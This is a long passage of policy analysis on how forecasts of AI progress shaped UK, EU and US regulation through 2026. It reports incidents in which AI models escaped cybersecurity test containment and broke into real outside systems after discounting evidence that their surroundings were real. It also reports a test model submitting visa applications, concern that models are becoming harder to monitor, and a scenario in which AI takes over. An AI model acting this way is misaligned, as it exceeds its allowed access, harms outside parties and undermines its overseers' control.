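The FCA looked further ahead when its board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. The FCA opened its call for views on January 26, 2026, six days after the Treasury Committee reported, so it had almost certainly planned the review beforehand. Mills published the results on July 6 in *The Mills Review*, which drew on 140 written submissions.

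The Mills Review predicts that people will let AI systems make more of their financial decisions within agreed limits, for example by moving savings to a better account. CMS's *The Mills Review* summarises four predicted shifts: firms will change how they work, customers will deal with them in new ways, competition will change, and financial crime will grow. Mills found the existing rules broadly sound. But *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) explains that supervisors could no longer look only at one firm at a time, because many firms will depend on the same AI systems.

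The recommendation on the regulatory perimeter bears more directly on mandates than the other six. The perimeter separates activities that need the FCA's authorisation from those that don't. If a technology company's general-purpose assistant recommends a pension, the FCA's power over that company depends on whether making the recommendation needs authorisation. Parliament and the Treasury set the perimeter, so the FCA can study it and propose a change but cannot extend its own authority, even if it finds a forecast convincing.

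A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says the FCA will review its regulatory perimeter within three to six months, between October 2026 and January 2027. The law firm also expected a paper on good and poor practice later in 2026, which would partly meet the committee's request for guidance. The rules on senior managers' responsibility and firms' duties to consumers stay as they are. So far, the Mills Review has affected the FCA's agenda, and the perimeter work could eventually lead to changes in statute if the Treasury acts on it.

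### Why supervisors could use scenarios

Supervisors could express the climate scenarios as losses in money, which helped. A bank already estimates how many loans will go bad, and a climate scenario gives it different assumptions for the same calculation. Supervisors can do something similar with an AI attack that stops a bank's payments for three days, by asking how many payments would fail, what the bank would owe its customers and whether other banks would run short of cash. They can't use a forecast that AI will match human experts by 2035 in such a calculation until someone works out how that would affect a borrower or a payment system.

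Supervisors also had the power to run tests before these scenarios existed. The Bank could ask banks about carbon prices without a new statute or rule, and it can do the same for AI. It also had staff whose job was to design tests and interpret the answers, which the American intelligence agencies' prediction market lacked for much of the time it operated.

A regular calendar made it easier to introduce new scenarios. The Financial Policy Committee publishes its report twice a year, and the Bank and the FCA survey firms' use of AI every two years. A scenario that arrives too late for one exercise can be used in the next, whereas if a forecast misses a rulemaking, the next one may be many years away. No study has separated the effects of these features. Low stakes probably helped too, since firms have less reason to fight a test that will not raise their capital requirements.

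Measuring everything as a financial loss leaves out some harms. The 2021 scenario with no additional action left out migration and conflict, although the Bank acknowledged that they would do enormous harm to people. An AI disaster that killed many people but left banks solvent would barely affect the results of a stress test, and preventing it would be the job of a regulator with a different mandate.

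## The EU AI Act: forecasts under a law with a fixed scope and calendar

The Bank of England could add AI to its stress tests because its statute lets it choose the scenarios. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, leaves the European Commission less choice. The Act lists banned and high-risk uses of AI, sets a numerical threshold for the most advanced models, and fixes the date when each group of duties begins. Its first bans took effect in February 2025 and its duties for providers of general-purpose models in August 2025. The Commission's AI Office supervises those providers, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2, 2026. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, advises on how to apply the Act.

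The legislators knew that the technology would change, so they included several ways to update the rules. Each has its own criteria, which determine what a forecast would have to show to justify an update.

### Who can change what

The Act's strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk". The definition, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, covers risks specific to the most capable models and includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, rights or society. Future harm can therefore count, as it can under the EU's precautionary case law, but someone has to show that it is foreseeable.

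| What can change | Who decides | Criterion | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for systemic risk | Commission, by delegated act | The threshold must reflect the state of the art | Three months for objections, or six if extended |
| Status of a single model | Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert | Abilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models | No set time |
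| High-risk uses within eight existing areas | Commission, by delegated act | Risk at least as great as that of uses already listed | Three months for objections, or six if extended |
| High-risk areas and banned practices | Parliament and Council | A new political decision | Often years, but under eight months for the 2026 amendments |

When the Commission adopts a delegated act, Parliament and the Council can block it but not amend it. The Commission can adopt delegated acts until August 2029, and this power renews unless Parliament or the Council objects.

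Designating a single model is simpler because it takes only a Commission decision. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria. These mostly describe a model as it is now, so a forecast would add little.

Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the compute threshold or of learning that a model will pass it, so they have to forecast their own compute use. They can usually do this easily, because companies reserve computing power well before they train a large model. A provider can then contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

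### Should the compute threshold rise?

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission "shall" amend this number when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art", for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. A forecast alone cannot meet this criterion, which concerns the technology as it stands. But officials can use one to decide when to start work, since the delegated act needed to amend the number takes months.

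In 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning published *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. They forecast that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10²⁶ (both 90 percent confidence intervals).

The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, had the same concern. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they explain that they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, while estimates pointed to hundreds of models above the compute threshold within a few years. The two counts are not directly comparable, because one provider can release many models. The experts wanted the Commission to update the threshold, make it easier to contest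 a classification, or consider measures other than compute.

Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ operations, the obvious remedy, would more than halve the number of models that exceed it, on Kumar and Manning's figures, but could also exclude some frontier models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

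If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10²⁶ in 2025, the Act would not have presumed that those models posed systemic risk, though the Commission could still have designated them individually. Kaplan's statement also casts some doubt on the forecast, because counts of models by compute rely partly on outside estimates. Anthropic has an interest in how regulators measure models, but it knows how much compute its own training runs used.

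Of the two developments that the Act mentions, more efficient hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because it lets more companies pass 10²⁵ operations, and better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they produce the same abilities with less compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by three quarters each year, abilities that took 10²⁵ operations in mid-2024 would take about 6 × 10²³ in mid-2026, far below the threshold. A model with those abilities would no longer be among the most advanced, which the Commission wants to single out, but it could be as dangerous as its 2024 equivalent.

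Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. It would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But to tell whether the duties applied to it, a company would have to know how much compute its rivals had used, and Kaplan's remark suggests that outsiders estimate this poorly.

Neither the forecast nor the drafters' warning had changed the threshold by July 27, 2026, the date of the consolidated text, although Parliament and the Council had just amended other parts of the Act. In hindsight, keeping it at 10²⁵ was probably better than raising it to 10²⁶, but there is no public sign that officials kept it there for this reason.

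### The yearly review of high-risk and banned uses

The European Commission must assess every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices (European Commission, *Article 112*). It must also complete a wider evaluation by August 2, 2028, and every four years after that. Between reviews, it can add a high-risk use by delegated act only if the use falls within an area already on the list, such as employment or critical infrastructure, and is at least as risky as the uses already there (Future of Life Institute, *Article 7*).

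The European Commission published its first yearly review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), on May 20, 2026. It is the best public record of what the AI Office accepts as evidence for changing the lists. Staff consulted the member states, received 547 responses to a public consultation, and examined 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. The incidents came from an OECD database that draws mainly on news coverage.

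Staff sorted the incidents into six groups. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and staff analyzed about 30 percent in more detail. One group was "hypothetical risks" that had caused no harm. Staff excluded these from the detailed analysis, which covered only damage that had happened or had been reasonably likely to happen. They would probably have put an AI forecast in the hypothetical group.

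The Act does not require this exclusion. Under its terms, the Commission must consider potential as well as current harm, and how widely people are likely to use a system. But in its report, the Commission requires "a demonstrable and comparable risk" before it will add a use, and treats technological novelty and public concern as insufficient.

There are good reasons for caution. The duties for high-risk uses had not yet begun, so nobody knew how well they would work, and the Act requires an objective method. Speculative harms are also difficult to compare with documented ones, such as those of software that sorts job applications. But the method makes reviewers slow to notice new risks. The latest incidents were almost a year old when the report came out, and the Commission proposed no change to the high-risk list.

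The Commission set several warnings aside for monitoring. One member state and several respondents were worried about chatbots that offer mental health support. The Commission found that most of these chatbots do not fit any high-risk use on the list, and decided to see how existing rules worked before considering a change. Another member state suggested banning AI systems intended to create malware that could damage critical infrastructure. The Commission replied that other EU laws seemed to cover the risk well enough. A ban on purpose-built malware tools would not have covered the general-purpose models that broke into outside systems in 2026, but the suggestion was an early warning about AI and cyberattacks.

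The Commission plans to monitor technological developments and emerging risks, as well as actual harm, for the next assessment, due in 2026. Forecasts may therefore have a better chance of influencing it.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists, which can bring a risk to the AI Office's attention at any time of year. The panel has 60 experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, and they also advise on how to classify and test models. A simple majority of the members (at least 31 of the 60) must agree before the panel can issue a formal "qualified alert", according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*.

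According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. This low standard of proof should suit uncertain predictions, but the panel must also describe the relevant facts and give a point of contact at the model's provider. It could issue an alert about an existing model that its members expect criminals to adapt to design a pathogen, but not about a forecast that some company will build a model capable of this by 2028, because there would be no model or provider to name.

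After an alert, the Commission may demand information or evaluate the model, but it does not have to, and Article 90 sets no deadline for it to decide.

### Companies' own forecasts in the Code of Practice

The most direct use of forecasts under the AI Act is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that sign its safety chapter write a safety framework that divides risks into tiers, for example by how much a model could help an attacker. Under Measure 1.1, they estimate when they "reasonably foresee that they will have a model that exceeds" the highest tier their existing models have reached. They may give time ranges or probability distributions, and may use surveys and forecasts produced with other companies. They must justify the estimates and state their assumptions and uncertainties.

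Suppose a company's best model can help a skilled attacker find flaws in software, and the next tier covers models that can break into a well-defended network on their own. The company might put the chance of having such a model at 30 percent by June 2027 and 70 percent by the end of that year. The AI Office could then hire suitable testers and ask about security before the model exists. The estimate is for when the company will have the model, which may be long before it goes on sale.

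The Code also requires signatories to develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. They must review their frameworks at least once a year and take into account how they expect to develop models over the next 12 months. One recital invokes the precautionary principle and calls for extrapolating from current research and adoption when identifying risks. Signatories must give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it.

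METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a section for estimating when a company's models will reach higher risk tiers. A company could fill this in with a vague range and many caveats. It also has reason to avoid a forecast that invites scrutiny, although it would be embarrassing if a model reached a tier much earlier than estimated. The AI Office can compare estimates with outcomes, but this would be slow. If six companies each made one forecast a year for each of four risks, it would take about four years to collect a hundred forecasts.

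The duty is also weaker than a rule, because companies choose whether to sign the Code. Meta declined to do so in 2025. Companies that do sign don't gain a legal presumption that they comply with the Act. This measure also doesn't oblige the AI Office to act on the forecasts it receives.

The expectation of rapid progress influenced the Code, since the recital on extrapolation refers to it. But no public document shows that a particular forecast led the drafters to include the timeline estimates. They may just as well have taken the idea from safety policies that some companies had already published.

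### Von der Leyen's prediction

In May 2025, two months before the Code came out, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made a much bolder forecast in a speech on the EU budget. She said that when officials negotiated the current budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that they now expected it in 2026.

In November a group of scientists published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the claim. Citing the Commission's answer to a request for the documents behind the claim, they said the Commission had relied on public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. The scientists called these statements marketing, driven by profit and ideology rather than evidence.

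The criticism of the sources is fair even if the prediction was reasonable. AI advanced so quickly in 2026, especially in mathematics, that the claim now looks more plausible than the scientists expected. But an official who bases a measure on chief executives' remarks has very little with which to explain or defend it if someone challenges it. The Commission could have cited expert surveys and compute trends, along with the disagreement between them.

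The prediction had no visible effect on the AI Act. The speech was about the budget, and an official who expects human-level AI soon may want to spend more on data centres before writing more rules. Six months after the speech, the Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's duties.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Parliament and Council adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), proposed on November 19, 2025, on July 8, 2026. It postpones the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

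The legislators give practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules, so keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs by more than it was worth. The recitals on the delay do not mention any forecast of AI progress. Ojanen and colleagues suggest a political reason, describing the Omnibus as a deregulatory response to growing geopolitical competition. Both explanations may be true, and neither involves a forecast that AI would become less dangerous.

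The new dates do rest on another kind of forecast, that the standards and authorities will be ready in time. The Commission had proposed that the duties for listed high-risk uses begin six months after it confirmed that enough standards and guidance were available, and no later than December 2, 2027. Parliament and the Council kept the final date but dropped the link to the Commission's confirmation. This gives companies certainty, but if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice as in 2026. Congress made a similar assumption in 2012 when it set a date for drones to enter American airspace.

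The delay does not apply to the duties that matter most for advanced AI, which are those for models with systemic risk. Someone who believed von der Leyen's prediction could therefore support the Omnibus without contradiction.

The same law also added a ninth prohibited practice. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, it covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect in December 2026, less than five months after legislators adopted it. They justified it by the widespread use of such systems, and the Commission's yearly review had also identified this gap in the law. The review came out after negotiations had begun, so it probably supported the ban more than it caused it. Existing harm was enough for legislators to change the statute within months, while the hypothetical risks in the review did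 not reach detailed analysis.

### Models that broke out of their tests

A few weeks after the Omnibus became law, AI companies began to disclose the kind of incident that forecasters had warned about for years. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. OpenAI's agents also hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

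It is unclear whether the Act covers such tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 14, 2026) raises the question of whether the law applies to models that escape a testing environment. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But signatories to the Code accept that they should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. A company could reply that a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's scope. However, the exemption is a weaker defence if the model was already on the market at the time of the test.

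The Commission first used its power to request information. The panel of scientists, appointed in June, held a special meeting on October 9 with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel's members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked the companies to report every case in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether it had affected the EU and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security.

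On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. An investigation could lead to a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These steps look like a response to incidents, because the special meeting and the requests came after the companies' disclosures and most of the known questions concern events that had already happened. However, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, cites a report that the Commission also asked about signs that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That question reflects a worry about a trend, although it too began with reports about existing models.

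The Act's calendar could also explain the timing of the Commission's requests. The Commission's power to fine model providers began on August 2, 2026, three days after Anthropic's first disclosure, so the Commission might have sent some requests that autumn even without the incidents. But it would have had less reason to choose these two companies or to ask about containment.

Earlier expectations probably matter more for the powers the Commission was using. In 2025, a year before these incidents, the Code's drafters had made loss of control one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The signatories had already promised to make these assessments, so the AI Office could ask how they had changed. Legislators had also created the panel in 2024, so its members were in place when the incidents became public.

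Events played a large part in shaping the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for these models, and legislators added most of the rules after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A product that millions of people could try may have persuaded legislators more than any forecast did. Forecasts then helped them decide which risks to include in the Act.

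To separate the two effects, a researcher would need the AI Office's plans from before July 30. The incidents only brought questions about containment forward if the plans already included them, but changed the agenda if the plans gave priority to another subject. The published record fits a change of agenda somewhat better, because the special meeting was outside the panel's regular schedule.

Supporters of stricter enforcement also rely heavily on the incidents. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use every available power, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories cite the newest models' capabilities and attacks on European computer systems. They also want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about compute and test results,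 which would help the AI Office judge the timeline estimates in the Code.

### Longer-term forecasts reach the AI Board

Officials do hear about the longer-term future. In November 2026, the AI Office briefed both the AI Board and the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, on recent technological developments. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* lists the briefing's topics as capabilities, incidents, industrial uses and the automation of AI research. Automated AI research is of interest largely because many forecasters expect it to speed up further progress.

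This is a change from July 2025, when the chairs and vice-chairs behind the Code's safety chapter complained that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following frontier AI and considering what it meant for the Office's work. They blamed constant urgent deadlines and recommended a dedicated foresight unit. The overview is evidence that someone now does part of that job, but not that the Office followed their advice.

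*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) starts from the premise that Europe must prepare for AI powerful enough to transform its economy and security. Much of it concerns guaranteed access to the most capable foreign systems, since building a European rival would be extremely expensive. Independent experts wrote the strategy between May and September 2026, without funding or instructions from any EU institution, government or company, and one of them presented it to the AI Board on November 18.

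The presentation brought the strategy to the Board's attention, but the Board did not commission the strategy, and listening to an overview does not mean endorsing it. The Board also lacks the power to carry out much of it. Securing access to foreign AI takes money and diplomacy, and the Act's compute threshold and list of high-risk uses would not help. National governments, whose representatives sit on the Board, could act on those proposals, so the strategy may have more effect through them than through the Act.

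Two days earlier, the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers had given it advice closer to its mandate. Their joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, recommends enforcing the AI Act effectively and letting regulation evolve with the technology. The advisers accept that low-risk uses may spread faster, but ask for stronger testing and human oversight of highly autonomous systems and of deployments that are hard to reverse. The Commission can follow part of this advice with its existing powers, regardless of when it expects human-level AI.

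## The United States and the United Kingdom: forecasts without a general AI statute

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a general law on AI like the EU's. Officials in either country who want to act on a forecast have to find a power in an older statute, ask companies to cooperate, or wait for legislators. American officials have tried all three since 2023. Their progress has depended more on who was president than on what forecasters expected.

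### A reporting duty under a 1950 statute

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023 consisted mostly of instructions to federal agencies. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, therefore classes it as applying primarily to the government. But one part imposed duties on companies, which a president can do only with authority from Congress. For that part, the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government collect information about industry's capacity to supply the country's defence.

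Companies developing the most powerful models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, safety tests and how they protected their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Until the department set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

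The order's drafters were planning for systems that did not exist yet. They defined the models of concern partly by what they might do, such as help non-experts make biological weapons or evade human control through deception. In 2023, no publicly known model had been trained with 10²⁶ operations. By outside estimates, the first appeared around early 2025.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which normally handles export controls, proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. Companies would report on training they had under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than about 15 companies. It argued that the armed forces and their suppliers would come to rely on these models, so the government needed to know whether the models would be available, reliable and secure. This prediction fits the Defense Production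 Act, which is about supplying the country's defence. A forecast that AI will match human experts by 2035 would have added little to the bureau's legal case.

Critics thought a law for mobilising factories was a poor basis for supervising software companies. No court decided the question. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and the department never finished the rule. Republicans had promised the revocation in their 2024 platform on the grounds that the order hindered innovation. The election explains the revocation well enough without assuming that people's expectations of AI had changed.

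Expectations about future models therefore affected the content of a duty that lasted about a year. Other influences included ChatGPT, which had made AI a political subject, and the promise several leading companies had already made to the White House in July 2023 to test their models before release. The bureau issued a proposal less than eleven months after the order, far faster than the EPA acted on nanomaterials, but only eight weeks before the election. A finished rule would have been harder to remove, because the new administration would normally have had to consult on its repeal.

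### The chip-export rule

The Commerce Department had much clearer authority over exports. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive wide discretion over technology that matters to national security, and exempts export rules from the usual duty to seek public comment first. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the department used the Act to issue a rule on the worldwide sale of advanced AI chips.

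Eighteen close allies could buy chips largely without limits. Most other countries faced caps, and existing bans on sales to countries such as China stayed in place. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department justified this partly by saying it expected advanced models to help hostile states, including with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The caps ran to the end of 2027, so officials also had to forecast how much computing power would matter by then.

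The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. It argued that the rule burdened American companies and offended friendly countries by ranking them below others. It did not argue that AI would be less powerful than its predecessors had thought. Six weeks later, at the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's hearing *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Representative Ashley Hinson praised the repeal and, in the same remarks, warned of severe consequences if China closed the gap in AI.

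The Biden and Trump administrations both expected AI to help decide which country would be strongest. Biden's officials concluded that the United States should ration its chips, while Trump's concluded that it should sell more of them to friendly countries before China could supply an alternative. The shared forecast supports either policy, so to choose between them, officials would need to forecast how many chips would reach China under each and how much those chips would speed up Chinese AI.

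The forecasts affected the content of the chip rule, but rivalry with China probably mattered more. The department had first restricted these chips in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Unlike drone registration, which failed in court because the agency lacked authority, the chip rule was well within the department's authority. It lasted four months because the same wide discretion allowed the next administration to drop it.

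### Who read *AI 2027*

In April 2025 a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario. In it, AI agents take over AI research during 2027 and produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by around the end of that year. In one of its two endings, competition with China leads the American government and the country's leading AI company to press on, and the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down and keep control of the AI, though a few people end up with enormous power.

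Its best-known reader in government is Vice President Vance, who indicated in a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it became dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. The scenario centres on a similar dilemma, so he may have taken its argument seriously. The interview is good evidence that the scenario got his attention, but he announced no change of policy in it, and he had already warned against excessive regulation of AI in a speech in Paris that February.

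People sometimes cite the House hearing of June 25, 2025 as a second example. Nobody named *AI 2027* in the oral session, but several speakers made similar predictions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified that "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, could be built by late 2026 or early 2027. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told members that the United States was in two races, one against China for commercial dominance and one of "humanity against time" to prepare for superintelligence. When Representative Nathaniel Moran asked where the red line was, Beall answered that the danger starts when AI can build its own successors, which is the turning point in *AI 2027*. Moran agreed with him.

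They may not have gotten these ideas from the scenario. Anthropic's leaders had been making the same forecast for months, and researchers have discussed self-improving AI for decades. Without the speakers' notes or the written statements, an investigator could not distinguish the influence of *AI 2027* from that of other sources.

The hearing is more useful as a record of how legislators respond to a forecast with a date. Representative Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members, then asked whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down. Representative Ritchie Torres wanted the country to pursue AI with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. For much of the session, members treated even a forecast of AI that nobody can control as a question about China. The committee's subject probably explains part of this, since the House created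 it to study competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The committee cannot itself send bills to the House floor.

Clark's proposals were modest for someone who expected a transformation within 18 months. He wanted standard tests for national security risks within a year, run with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests models under voluntary agreements. When Representative Ro Khanna asked about compulsory outside checks for high-risk uses, Clark said it was too early because the tests did not exist yet. This answer also served Anthropic's interest, since the company would be subject to such checks. But it shows that a forecast of imminent change can be a reason against a rule as well as for one, if nobody yet knows what the rule should require.

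After the hearing, the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan gave CAISI a leading role in evaluating the national security risks of frontier models. CAISI was already doing such tests and the industry wanted it to continue, which could explain the decision without any influence from the hearing or *AI 2027*. No agency rule appears to cite the scenario.

A different prediction, that regulation would cost the United States its lead over China, had a more visible effect the following year. In May 2026 the White House invited technology executives to the signing of an order on frontier models. According to Fortune (2026), Trump cancelled the event because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger that lead. He gave this reason in public, which is rare in this field. In June he signed a later version without a ceremony, and officials described it as a voluntary collaboration with participating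 companies. He did not need evidence for the prediction, just as he would not have needed it for *AI 2027*, because an order that imposes no duties on anyone needs no rulemaking record.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration went further that autumn, again without binding rules. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance spoke at the launch and praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating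 them. Sixteen months after the interview about *AI 2027*, Vance, its most senior known reader, was still defending the policy he had held before he read it.

On the same day, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Forecasters use "superintelligence" for systems that do not exist yet, but the administration now uses nearly the same word for ordinary software. Counting mentions of the word in official documents will therefore be a misleading way to measure the influence of forecasts from then on.

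Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He wrote that many people consider the technology "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This comparison is the closest the official explanation comes to a forecast, and Trump used it to argue that the country should stay ahead. The Force answers to the president and his chief of staff. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the Force is to produce a report setting out AI's risks and opportunities and defining the federal government's responsibilities. The Force is also meant to prevent excessive regulation, according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

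The Force adopted its charter at its first meeting on October 15, and its report is due 120 days later, around February 12, 2027. Members also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Part of that study will have to address future risks, so it is the most obvious way for forecasts to reach the Force.

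The same week, the Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of problems. No binding legal requirement to report incidents is known, though the warning sounds like one. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the defence official Emil Michael, a vice chair of the Force, will build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, so the warning responded to an event rather than a prediction.

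At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to deadlines. By December 31, four weeks later, each would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each would have minimum internal standards for those controls and would aim to convene an independent board committee to review its compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

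Officials' main worry is fairly clear from the White House's statement, which said the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Models had accessed systems in this way in the containment failures that companies disclosed over the summer.

| Step in 2026 | Legal force | Likeliest prompt | Level of effect |
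|---|---|---|---|
| Accord, September 29 | Voluntary, without dates | Unclear: the summer's incidents and concern for the American lead both fit | Attention |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 4 | A presidential task force with no power over companies | American leadership in a technology that officials expect to be enormous | Agenda |
| Warning on late reports, October | None so far; a reporting system is planned | An incident with a test model | Agenda |
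| Dates for auditors and controls, December | Voluntary | Models that entered outside systems | Timing, though only of companies' own promises |

At the 2025 hearing, Clark predicted that without a federal framework, an accident or serious misuse would bring "really, really extreme overregulation". Beall expected a response like the one that followed accidents at nuclear power plants. When incidents occurred in 2026, there was still no federal framework, and the federal response was a set of voluntary promises. Nobody died in these incidents, so they hardly test the prediction. Still, forecasts of what regulators will do need checking, as forecasts of AI risk do.

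### Could a promise become enforceable?

One vice chair of the Force, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a regulator with legal powers over companies. Its statute bans unfair and deceptive practices in most industries and does not mention AI. If a company tells the public that an outside auditor monitors the safety of its models but has never hired one, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. It would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. A company that promised only to "aim" for a board meeting faces little risk of such a case.

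Forecasts are more relevant to the ban on unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. In 2016 the FTC ruled against LabMD, a medical laboratory with poor data security, and reasoned that a practice can be unfair even if the chance of injury is small, as long as the injury would be very large. The judges in *Ethyl* had reasoned the same way about lead. A federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order in 2018 because it was too vague to follow, but the court did not decide what "likely" means.

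Suppose the FTC wanted to act against a developer based on a forecast of a 10 percent chance of a mass-casualty attack within five years. It would rely on its reasoning in *LabMD*. The developer would reply that a 10 percent chance is not "likely" in plain English, and since *Loper Bright* a court would decide for itself what the word means. Most victims also would not be the developer's customers. The FTC would have a stronger case against a company whose agents had already broken into customers' systems.

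Campaigners want the government to have better information before it has to make such choices. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, under which companies would disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The proposal addresses the same turning point as *AI 2027* but does not depend on the date forecast there. It would affect the agenda if the Force took it up in its February report. Making disclosure compulsory would probably require a new law, since the president has already revoked the order on which the last federal reporting duty was based.

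### California, New York and Illinois

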